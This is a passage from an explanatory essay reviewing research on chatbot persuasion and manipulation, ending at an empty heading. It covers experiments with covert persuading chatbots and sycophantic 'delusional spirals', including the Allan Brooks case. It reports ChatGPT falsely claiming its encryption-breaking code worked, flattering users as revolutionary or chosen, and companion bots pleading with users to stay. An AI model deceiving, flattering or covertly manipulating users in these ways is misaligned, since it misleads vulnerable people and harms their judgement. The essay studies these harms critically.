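Self-enhancement covers achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers care for other people and the wider world. Each category is weighted by its number of questions. Before applying the formula, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer, so that people who rate everything highly don't appear to have stronger values. A positive score means a person gives more weight to their own interests than to their relations with others.

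All the groups started with personal-focus scores below zero. After the conversations, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, compared with the group that read the text. Answers were on a six-point scale, and the increases were between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the increase came from self-enhancement, as people gave their own success more weight but didn't report caring much less about others. By the third dilemma, the differences from the reading group were close to zero.

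The cause of the shift is unclear. The fixed text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, while the chatbots could raise new ones. The conversations also gave people a few more minutes to think. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models lean towards the individualistic values of the societies that produced most of their training text, but they didn't test this. How much people liked the chatbot didn't predict how far their priorities moved, so asking users whether an adviser seemed good or fair might not reveal its influence.

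Values in the sense of lasting principles probably didn't change here, since the shift had gone by the next task. The experiment measured which values people put first while making a judgement, and that can still matter if they act on the judgement immediately. Suppose Petra asks a chatbot at eleven at night whether to drop her accountancy course, and emails the college before going to bed. It won't help her much if her usual priorities have returned by breakfast. (A shift towards personal achievement might, of course, have persuaded her to keep the course.)

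### Moral judgements after five minutes of argument

A chatbot that argues for something may have a longer-lasting effect. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight scenes were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. After rating each of four scenes, participants discussed it for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their rating without revealing this aim. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each scene again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the scenes again about two weeks later.

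| | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People's moral judgements shifted after five minutes of argument with a chatbot, and the shift lasted at least two weeks, but the chatbot may not have caused all of it. It argued for leniency when a person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. It therefore always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where many of them might have moved anyway.

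A woman whose settled view of the manager is about 5 might give a higher or lower rating depending on her mood. If she first says 8, the chatbot argues for leniency, and if she first says 2, it argues for strictness. In both cases, her return to 5 two weeks later looks like persuasion. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The table's row for neutral conversations doesn't show it because that row combines high and low first ratings, and an 8 and a 2 that both drift to 5 have an average of 5 before and after. The risk is greater than usual here because Teng and colleagues chose scenes that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle on average, so a very high or low first rating was more likely to be temporary.

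They answer this objection by splitting the scenes from the neutral conversations into those that people first rated above 5 and those they first rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five-minute conversation, while the ratings that the chatbot argued against did. This is decent evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect.

Teng and colleagues' check on the two-week result is weaker. They compared ratings straight after the conversation with ratings two weeks later. The high ratings from the neutral conversations fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. They take this to mean that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two sets of ratings also narrowed, because the neutral ones fell without any argument. To show how much of the effect survived, they would have to compare the whole change,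 from the first rating to the last, with the change in neutral ratings that started equally high, and they don't report that comparison. Some of the effect may well have lasted two weeks, but the figures in the table probably overstate how much.

The experiment measured judgements of particular scenes, although the paper's title refers to moral values. If the woman becomes more lenient about the manager, she may still care about fairness as much as before but think this manager was under pressure. The effect also didn't extend reliably to a closely related judgement. Two weeks later, the chatbot had made no detectable overall difference to how severely people wanted to punish the person in the scene.

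Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, because participants found the arguing chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. Asking them what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a stronger test.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In each of these experiments, the researchers ensured that the relevant conversation took place. In ordinary use, a chatbot designed to change someone's mind would have to wait for the subject to come up or risk raising it unprompted. To study this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, some participants' assistants began arguing against their views on universal basic income, a regular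 payment from the government to everyone. The researchers instructed the assistants to do this only where it fitted naturally into the conversation, and at most once per session. Others kept the normal assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on the policy, these shifts would be worth roughly 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

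The main reason seems to be that the assistants did very little covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues chose a subject related to everyday worries about money and work, and added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. Even so, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned. People whose assistant argued for it had an average of three conversations that mentioned it, and those whose assistant argued against it had 1.8. A typical conversation of this kind had about 54 words on the subject. That is roughly 100 to 160 words per person over eight weeks, fewer than the 212 in a typical open conversation.

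The effect also didn't clearly build up over time. Weekly surveys showed no steady growth, and people whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the subject weren't more persuaded. The second comparison is a weak test of repetition, because the third of people with the most openings had only about one more persuasive conversation than the third with the fewest. The estimated effect was largest among people who had an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, and smaller when openings from the whole previous week were counted. This would fit an effect that fades, but people weren't randomly assigned to these groups, which depended on what they chose to talk about.

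Even though this attempt was restrained, people with the covert assistant found it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They had still used it about as much as everyone else during the study. A company whose only aim is to keep people using its product therefore has some reason not to argue with them.

These results should make us more sceptical that a chatbot can slowly change people's convictions through occasional remarks on subjects they seldom discuss. But an engagement-optimised chatbot could influence someone differently. The covert assistant had to find openings and argue against the user, whereas Petra raises the water company herself every night, and a chatbot can keep her talking by agreeing with her. Her interest and the chatbot's encouragement could also reinforce each other, while the experiment's instructions limited the assistant to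 one attempt at persuasion per session.

A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to her situation. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented it favourably to some and gave others a balanced view. The favourable version improved people's opinion of social media by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 standard deviations of that improvement remained three weeks later. So a chatbot's influence on an opinion can last for weeks when people discuss the subject with it. Velez and colleagues did not test the effect of discussing a subject every evening for six months with a chatbot that takes the user's side.

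## When a chatbot tells a user they have a special mission

When a chatbot gives a user a mission, it usually expands on the user's own idea. According to Stanford HAI, the pattern begins when a person presents an unusual, grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea. The chatbot restates the idea as more important than the person had thought, and the person spends more time on it, which gives the chatbot more to build on.

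Suppose Petra asks why the water readings changed in March. The chatbot could tell her that laboratories sometimes change their methods. If it tells her instead that hardly anyone would have spotted the change, she may spend the weekend copying five years of results into a spreadsheet. On Monday the chatbot can praise the spreadsheet, and it may add that the whole town ought to see it. Within a week of asking her question, she may feel she has a duty to her neighbours. The chatbot never disagreed with her, and each reply went only a little further than her last message.

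### Allan Brooks's three weeks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He had no history of mental illness. Three weeks later he believed he had to save the world's computer networks. Nolan (2025) reports in Fortune that the conversation exceeded a million words and 300 hours. The New York Times obtained the transcript, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the newspaper's account.

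Early on, Brooks remarked that people seemed to be modelling a four-dimensional universe in two dimensions. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, sees that exchange as the point where ChatGPT moved from straightforward answers to flattery. The chatbot later called his vague idea about numbers and time revolutionary. Brooks hadn't finished high school and was sceptical, so eight hours after his first question he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT said he didn't, and listed people without degrees who had changed the world.

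When Brooks wanted proof, the chatbot wrote real programs to break standard encryption. They made little headway, but it reported success, and this supposed proof gave him his mission. A real break would have put banks and governments in danger, so the chatbot told him to warn them. It drafted messages to security professionals and government agencies, and recommended that he add "independent security researcher" to his LinkedIn profile. Only one person replied. The chatbot said the others' silence showed how serious his findings were, and later told him that a security agency was probably watching him. By then he was skipping meals and his work was suffering.

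Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He stopped believing in his discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero. But when the reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the middle of his conversation to continue, both responded much as ChatGPT had. Gemini probably did better for Brooks because it received the whole story in a single message and had no earlier replies of its own to stay consistent with.

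Few cases show a chatbot supplying a purpose as clearly as Brooks's. He began with a question about pi, and in the transcript the chatbot raises the danger and tells him what to do about it. This aim took over his days. The chatbot also planned for his future, drawing up business plans that included jobs for his friends.

It is harder to say whether engagement optimisation was responsible. Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist who read the transcript, suspects that chatbots learned this kind of urgency from thrillers and film scripts in their training text. Training for engagement is another possible source. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research at OpenAI, told the reporters that the company optimises ChatGPT for retention, not engagement, meaning it wants people to come back regularly but not to stay for hours. But someone with a mission has a reason to come back every day. Milton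 (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that Brooks is now suing OpenAI, so a court may eventually see more of how the company trained the model.

### What 19 people's chat logs contain

Moore and his colleagues collected logs like Brooks's from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They had a language model label 391,562 messages for 28 features, such as whether the chatbot claimed to have feelings, and published the results in March 2026 as *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In 37.5%, the chatbot said that the user or what they were discussing had grand significance.

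Several of the 19 users decided to act on their beliefs. One came to believe they had invented a way to see the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another tried to found a church. A third showed the chatbot articles that contradicted their belief that it was sentient. The chatbot dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others were suppressing. The study labelled messages and summarised what happened to the users, but it didn't measure their values or sense of meaning before or after the conversations.

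The 37.5% figure may be too high. To check the labels, the researchers had people read 20 messages for each feature. The language model had marked 13 of the 20 messages for this feature as ascribing grand significance, but most of the readers agreed with only 4 of those labels. At that rate, the true figure would be nearer 12%. Twenty messages are too few for a reliable estimate, and the readers often disagreed with one another, but all the errors in this check were false positives. Even at 12%, about one in eight replies would ascribe grand significance.

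Many of the participants came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. Others had already appeared in news stories. Since everyone in the study reported harm, we can't use it to estimate what share of all users are harmed. Futurism quotes the group's founder as saying that the findings match 350 cases people have submitted to the group, and Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through such an episode. These reports make it hard to doubt that such episodes happen, but estimating how often would also require knowing how many people used the same chatbots without trouble.

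The study has no comparison group either. Chatbots may also tell many users who come to no harm that their ideas are historic. If so, the praise alone wouldn't explain why these 19 were harmed.

Conversations continued for longer after a message of grand significance, as they did after the romantic messages and claims of sentience described earlier. The method can't show that such messages keep people talking, because the researchers compared messages at the same relative point in their conversations and counted how many were still to come. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages after it, and one halfway through a 20-message conversation has 10, regardless of content. The comparison therefore mostly reflects whether these messages are more common in long conversations than in short ones.

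These claims might be more common in long conversations because they hold people's attention. It might also take hundreds of messages for a conversation to turn to cosmic significance, or the people most excited by an idea may talk the longest and invite the most praise. A few people's habits could strongly affect the pattern, because three of the 19 logs contain more than half of all the messages.

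### How often it happens in ordinary use

To estimate a rate, researchers have to start from ordinary conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. They looked for three kinds of distortion. In Petra's case, reality distortion would mean coming to believe something false about the water. Value judgement distortion would mean adopting the chatbot's view of whether the water mattered more than the choir, against her own values. Action distortion would mean acting against her values, perhaps by sending an accusing letter that the chatbot had written for her.

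A small Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest:

| Grade | Reality | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Claude flatters the user or lets a small error pass | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values | The user asks for direction on minor decisions |
| Moderate | It supports a questionable belief | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user hands over some significant decisions |
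| Severe | It confirms a delusion or makes up information | The user leaves moral judgement to it systematically | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

These grades measure a conversation's potential to distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions, whether or not it did so. When checked, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human grader's, but this is a lenient standard that counts "moderate" as a match for "severe".

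Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. Only some of these would involve a special mission, because the category also includes imagined stalkers and false medical claims.

The rate for users could also be different from the rate for conversations. Suppose everybody has ten conversations a week. If each severe conversation involved a different person, 0.76% of users would have one that week. If the same few people had nothing but severe conversations, the share of users would be 0.076%.

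In one group of severe conversations, Claude agreed that users were prophets, shamans, chosen ones or God, using phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy". In another, users claimed to be time-travellers or cosmic warriors with a special role, and often cited other chatbots' agreement as further evidence, though such agreement is not independent evidence when the chatbots all tend to agree with their users.

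In the moderate and severe cases involving beliefs about reality, Claude endorsed what users already believed more often than it made something up, and the claims grew over the course of most conversations. Brooks's chatbot went further and made up a successful attack on encryption.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice, which many said they regretted. Companies can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to find messages that users regret sending, but not missions that users still believe in.

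This gives a company another reason not to train on raw ratings, which can also teach a chatbot to flatter. The model of people's preferences that Anthropic uses to train Claude had a weaker bias. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose among replies to invented prompts, the rate of disempowering replies changed little.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually taken place. They found completed reality distortion in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations and completed action distortion in 0.018%. They detected no completed distortion of value judgements. (They do report ratings for some in the separate set, which isn't a sample of ordinary use.)

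Single transcripts probably reveal little of this. The classifier depended on signs such as a user expressing regret in the same conversation. Suppose a chatbot persuades Petra in September that her choir is trivial compared with the water supply, and in October she is glad to have left. A transcript from October would contain no regret or record of what she thought of singing in January. To find the change, somebody would need to know what she valued before she started talking to the chatbot and follow her across conversations.

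### Whether users were already becoming ill

Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little, talk for hours and feel chosen, with or without a chatbot. People have also had delusions about radio and television, which shaped the content of those delusions without necessarily causing them. Perhaps Brooks would have found a mission in something else that May.

The clinicians who considered Brooks's case disagreed. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought his use of cannabis, which can cause psychosis, was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological trouble, though he did smoke more as the conversation became stressful. The therapist he began seeing afterwards, in July, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. But Vasan also thought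 the chatbot had turned a small problem into a severe one.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested the rival explanation on the logs of the same 19 users. If chatbots only echo people who are becoming ill, then a chatbot's delusional messages shouldn't help to predict what the user writes next, once the user's own earlier messages are taken into account. The researchers modelled each user message like this:

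log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages + influence of the user's own

They modelled the chatbot's messages in the same way. Each delusional message adds to an influence, which then fades. (Log-odds are a scale on which adding 0.69 doubles the odds.)

| Influence | Strength at first | Turns until half has faded | Average over the logs |
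|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The statistical model fitted the data much worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user. With 390,000 messages, even a weak influence would be statistically significant, so its size matters more. On average, the chatbot's influence raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by a little under half, about as much as the user's own earlier messages did.

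Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but that effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence overall, roughly tripling the odds that it would endorse a delusion. Once a chatbot had said that something was momentous, it tended to go on saying so. This fits what happened with Gemini, which rejected Brooks's discovery when told about it in a new conversation but supported it when taking over the existing conversation halfway through. Making chatbots less flattering might therefore not be enough, since a chatbot could keep a delusion going just by being consistent.

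The test shows that one thing tended to come before another, not that one caused the other. A language model labelled each message as delusional or not, and it made mistakes. If it missed a user's hint at a delusion, the chatbot's enthusiastic reply would wrongly appear to have started the delusion. A worsening illness could also make someone's messages more delusional from day to day in ways that show up in the test as the chatbot's influence. An experiment would settle the matter, but trying to induce delusions in people would be unethical.

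The Decoder describes a simulation in which a chatbot flattered users by choosing the reply that best confirmed what they had said, whether or not it was true. When the chatbot flattered in every round, half of the simulated users became more than 99% confident of something false. Even when it flattered only 10% of the time, such outcomes were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. So a spiral doesn't in principle require an illness. But real people also have friends, jobs and sleep to interrupt them, and we can't learn from a simulation how many of them would become that confident.

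Sharma and colleagues found that potential distortion became more common as users' signs of vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, became more severe. Both explanations predict this, because vulnerable people may be easier to lead and may also arrive with stranger beliefs. The logs fit best with chatbots prolonging and enlarging delusions, and are much weaker evidence that a chatbot can start one in somebody who would otherwise have stayed well. Prolonging a delusion may still be enough to harm a person's sense of purpose. Suspecting for one evening that he had revolutionised mathematics might have done Brooks little harm, but as the belief lasted he neglected his work and wrote to government agencies.

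### Whether newer models do this less

OpenAI said that GPT-5, released in August 2025, would be less sycophantic than its earlier models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, compared it with GPT-4o. Most of the 19 users' chats whose model Moore's team could identify were with GPT-4o. In the comparison, another language model played a user with signs of mania, a conspiracy theory or a pseudoscientific idea, and research assistants graded each reply. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-5 showed about a third as much flattery, escalation, support for delusions and harmful advice as GPT-4o. It still flattered users and seldom contradicted them.

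The two models referred users to outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth reply and less and less afterwards. GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on, which is when someone like Brooks would have needed it.

Among Claude conversations that users had rated, the share with at least moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June, soon after Anthropic released its Claude 4 models. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The rise was too gradual for the new models to explain all of it. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

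Results like these also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues also tested the models through the programming interface, which most researchers use, and GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly there as in the ChatGPT app. When they retested one model through that interface two months later, its behaviour had reversed, although its name was the same. Their test conversations also lasted only 20 turns, while Brooks's ran to more than 5,000 exchanges. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed a delusion, which a test that begins with a fresh conversation may never reveal.

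## What separates persuasion from manipulation

Persuading someone, in the narrow sense philosophers use here, means giving them reasons they can think over and reject. ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks many reasons to believe in his discovery, and he thought about them for three weeks. If that was manipulation, then giving someone reasons is not enough to avoid manipulating them.

Philosophers disagree about what else it takes, and their accounts give different verdicts on feeds and chatbots. Three cases bring out the differences:

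- The feed: Petra replies to posts about the water supply, so her feed shows her more of them, until they fill most of her evenings.
- The plea: a user says goodnight to her companion chatbot, and it answers "Please don't leave, I need you!", one of the lines that De Freitas and colleagues found keep people talking.
- The praise: a chatbot tells Brooks that his vague idea about numbers and time is revolutionary.

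### Getting round someone's reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, with a major revision in March 2026) begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do one thing but she plans to do another. He could charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement. People ordinarily call such tactics manipulation, so a definition should explain what they have in common.

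One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest case would be subliminal advertising, if a message flashed too quickly to notice could really make a viewer buy a Coke. But none of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's reason, since she can feel guilty and still think about what to do. A looser definition that covers any non-rational influence would include his tactics, but also a gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet and a smart jacket at a job interview.

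Some philosophers therefore say that a manipulator damages a person's reasoning instead of bypassing it. Massimo Renzo, whom the encyclopedia quotes, thinks manipulators exploit our ability to act on reasons to make us respond to our reasons badly. This describes Brooks well. Warning governments would have been sensible if he really had broken standard encryption, so he went further into the mistake by acting sensibly on it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a similar definition to test chatbots. It counts influence as manipulative when that influence deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason.

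It is hard to judge whether a feed has damaged someone's response to their reasons, because people have many reasons at once. Reading about the water supply until midnight makes sense if Petra wants to understand the test results, but very little sense if she wants to pass her accountancy exams. To say that the feed damaged her response, we have to say which reason should have taken priority.

### Trickery

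Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's psychological levers. There are three levers, each with ideal settings:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant.
- Desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do.
- Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

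To manipulate someone is to try to move their beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ideally should be. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello by using a misplaced handkerchief to suggest that Othello's wife is unfaithful, and then encouraging his jealousy.

The same technique can be innocent in one conversation and manipulative in another, depending on why the speaker uses it. Describing starving children to a friend in vivid detail isn't manipulative if you want the friend to feel as sad as the situation deserves, but it is if you want to distract them from asking about some missing money.

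Noggle's example of sulking is close to the plea. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. He is trying to make his wishes count for more in her decision than they should, but he isn't deceiving her, because she already knows what he wants.

For Noggle, the ideal settings are the ones the influencer considers ideal. This makes manipulating like lying, which means asserting what you don't believe, whether or not it is true. So a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears isn't manipulating anybody, though Noggle thinks he may be doing something worse. By the same reasoning, a friend who believed that Brooks had revolutionised mathematics would not have manipulated him by saying so, however much harm it did.

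The main counterexamples are tactics that involve no trick. A teenager who nags for a new phone may wear the parent down without causing any false beliefs or unsuitable emotions.

### Pressure

Nagging fits better with the view that manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of this view in 1986, with the example of a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms. This isn't coercion, because refusing would be awkward but possible. Iago is the obvious counterexample, because he manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

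We could define manipulation as "trickery or pressure", which covers both Iago and the doctor but leaves open what they have in common. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* explains that if the different forms have nothing in common, we can't assume they all deserve the same moral response or the same legal ban.

In 2025 Noggle suggested that trickery and pressure both involve a mistake. Someone who has been tricked has a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while someone under pressure acts against their own better judgement. The plea might work through pressure, since many of the people who stayed in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment kept saying they wanted to leave. But a patient who cares more about getting on with the doctor than about avoiding an unnecessary pill may not be making a mistake.

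Other philosophers doubt that any single definition will work. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting a weakness, hiding what one is doing and having effects the person doesn't want. The more of these features an influence has, the more clearly it is manipulation, with no sharp boundary. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) takes a similar approach to chatbots. It lists features such as hidden intentions (including wanting to retain the user), exploited vulnerabilities and personal targeting, and an influence needn't have all of them to count as manipulation.

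### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that the difference depends on whether the person is aware of the influence. They imagine someone who loves martinis but thinks she ought not to drink. In one version, her friends parade perfect martinis in front of her. In another, friends who know that she worries about her weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues think that only the friends who post the articles manipulate her, even though they improve her decision by her own standards. She can recognise the temptation of the martinis and take it into account, but she doesn't know that her friends posted the articles to influence her.

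Susser and colleagues' strongest real example comes from a leaked Facebook document that an Australian newspaper reported on in 2017. According to the newspaper, the document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 when they felt stressed, useless or like a failure. Facebook called the report misleading. Susser and colleagues say that if a company did this, it would undoubtedly be manipulation, because the influence would be hidden, exploit a weakness and target individuals. They consider only the hiddenness strictly necessary for manipulation.

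An influence can be open even if people don't understand every detail of it. A smoker knows roughly why there is a diseased lung on the packet without knowing the psychology of disgust. But if the alcohol industry had paid officials to put the pictures there so that smokers would take up drinking, the influence would have been hidden, because it would have relied on smokers' reasonable but false assumption about why the pictures were there.

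Susser and colleagues also think people can be manipulated without acting any differently as a result. Petra might have left the choir anyway once her son had gone, but on their account her feed could still have manipulated her by interfering with how she made the decision.

Guilt trips are a problem for this account because they are often open. Michael Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing how guilty this will make her feel, and she cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues accept that their account doesn't count open guilt trips as manipulation. In their view, if the daughter can't resist, her father has coerced her, and if she can, she has acted on bad reasons. More recent work tends to be less strict. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*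 (2026), for example, describes manipulation as "often" covert.

Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. By that account, if a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride, the salesman has not manipulated him, even though he treats every other customer the same way. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this by judging practices instead of single encounters. They call a strategy a manipulative practice if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation. The salesman's usual pitch could meet that test even if this buyer saw through it.

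### Indifference to reasons

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively when two conditions hold:

1. They aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a particular method.
2. They disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A company might spend a year testing the wording of a notification and still be careless in Klenk's sense, if it didn't choose the wording to help people see their reasons for acting. Klenk's best example is a meditation app that sends reminders. The reminders aren't manipulative if the designers chose them because they help people see why they might want to meditate, but they are if the designers would have chosen them anyway because they increase use of the app.

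This definition covers both the father's guilt trip and hidden tricks, but it also covers much of ordinary life, including many sales and much of what parents do to get small children to put on their coats. Klenk accepts this, and says that manipulation is often permissible and that the word shouldn't imply criticism. That position is consistent, but most people who complain that an app manipulated them mean that somebody did something wrong, and under this definition they would need a separate argument to show that.

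The account also counts some helpful influences as manipulative. Suppose X chose its bonus for replies between mutual followers only because the bonus keeps people on the site. If the bonus lifted the choir's recording to the top of Petra's feed, X would have manipulated her, even if the recording led her to return to choir practice. X might answer that people tend to reply to posts they value. If X really chose the bonus for that reason, the choice would not be careless.

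### The three cases compared

These accounts are easier to apply if we first imagine people in place of the software: an editor who picks Petra's posts to hold her attention, a friend who pleads with the user to stay, and an adviser who knows that Brooks's idea is ordinary. Would each of them be manipulating?

| Account | The feed | The plea | The praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason entirely | No, she reads the posts and thinks about them | No, she can consider the plea and refuse | No, he reasons about what he hears |
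| Trickery | Yes, if the editor thinks the posts deserve less of her attention | Yes, if the friend exaggerates the need or gives it undue weight | Yes, it gives him a false belief and unwarranted excitement |
| Pressure | No, nobody makes it unpleasant to stop reading | Yes, leaving means feeling guilty | Not at first |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if she doesn't realise why she is seeing the posts | No, unless the friend hides the real reason for wanting her to stay | Yes, he takes flattery for an honest opinion |
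| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes, if the friend would say anything that worked | Yes |

The accounts overlap most on the chatbot's praise, because it is deceptive and deception is manipulation under both the trickery and hidden-influence accounts. The chatbot pressures Brooks only later, when it tells him that he must warn the authorities and that he would feel responsible for the consequences of staying silent.

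They disagree most sharply about the plea, which is open but unpleasant to refuse. A similar case involves Uber drivers. When they tried to log off, the app might ask "Are you sure you want to go offline?" and tell them demand was high. Susser and colleagues judge this not manipulative, because it was neither hidden nor significantly targeted. They would worry if Uber timed the messages to days when a driver's bills were due. By the same reasoning, a companion that pleaded only on nights when its user had mentioned feeling lonely would be harder to defend than one that pleaded with everybody.

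The choice of account also affects which of a companion chatbot's tactics look worst. A chatbot that role-plays grabbing the user's arm applies obvious pressure, while one that hints it has one more thing to say applies hardly any. But if the chatbot has nothing in particular to say and produces the hint because it delays people, Susser and colleagues' account gives more reason to worry about the hint than the arm-grabbing, because the hint is better hidden.

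The verdicts on the feed depend on what the editor believes and what Petra knows. She probably knows that software ranks her posts. She may not know how much weight it gives to replies, or that arguing led it to show her more arguments.

Influence marked "yes" in the table isn't necessarily wrong overall. The encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away seems justified on balance, though finding another way would have been better. We might say the same of a companion chatbot that made her feel guilty about going back.

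### Can software manipulate without intending to?

The editor, the friend and the adviser all have intentions. The encyclopedia considers an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whichever increase engagement. It could easily arrive at tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers have suggested several ways to describe this:

- Manipulation requires no intention or state of mind, so the algorithm manipulates.
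- Manipulation requires an intention, so the algorithm doesn't manipulate.
- Manipulation in the full sense requires an intention, but software can manipulate in a looser sense.
- Manipulation requires only a lack of concern for how one's influence works, and software can operate without any such concern.
- The algorithm manipulates if its designers didn't take enough care to prevent it.

People can manipulate others without consciously intending to. Kate Manne's example is Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents seem meant to make them feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend that. Still, Joan's feelings about her relatives explain the presents, and a ranking formula may have nothing comparable to those feelings.

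Klenk's later "indifference" account of manipulation, which Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* describes, looks at what a design does instead of what anyone intended. A website, for example, can serve the function of keeping people on it even if nobody planned that. The account offers a way to say that a company can manipulate people even when an algorithm chooses its tactics, without counting a chatbot that produces a manipulative sentence by pure chance.

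In chatbots, this distinguishes tactics selected for their effects from accidental ones. Chai's app picked the reply that its reward model predicted would keep the user talking, so keeping the user talking was the reply's function. A plea that a language model had picked up from novels would have no such function at first, but it would gain one if the company noticed that pleading brought people back and kept it for that reason.

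In 2021 Klenk also suggested that machines might be unable to influence people in any other way, because most of them couldn't understand causes, let alone reasons. That argument looks weaker now, because Petra's chatbot can explain that a laboratory may have changed its methods and list the reasons for and against her theory. It is still debatable whether the chatbot aims to reveal reasons to her, but a company can train it to give them.

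### What evidence each part of a charge needs

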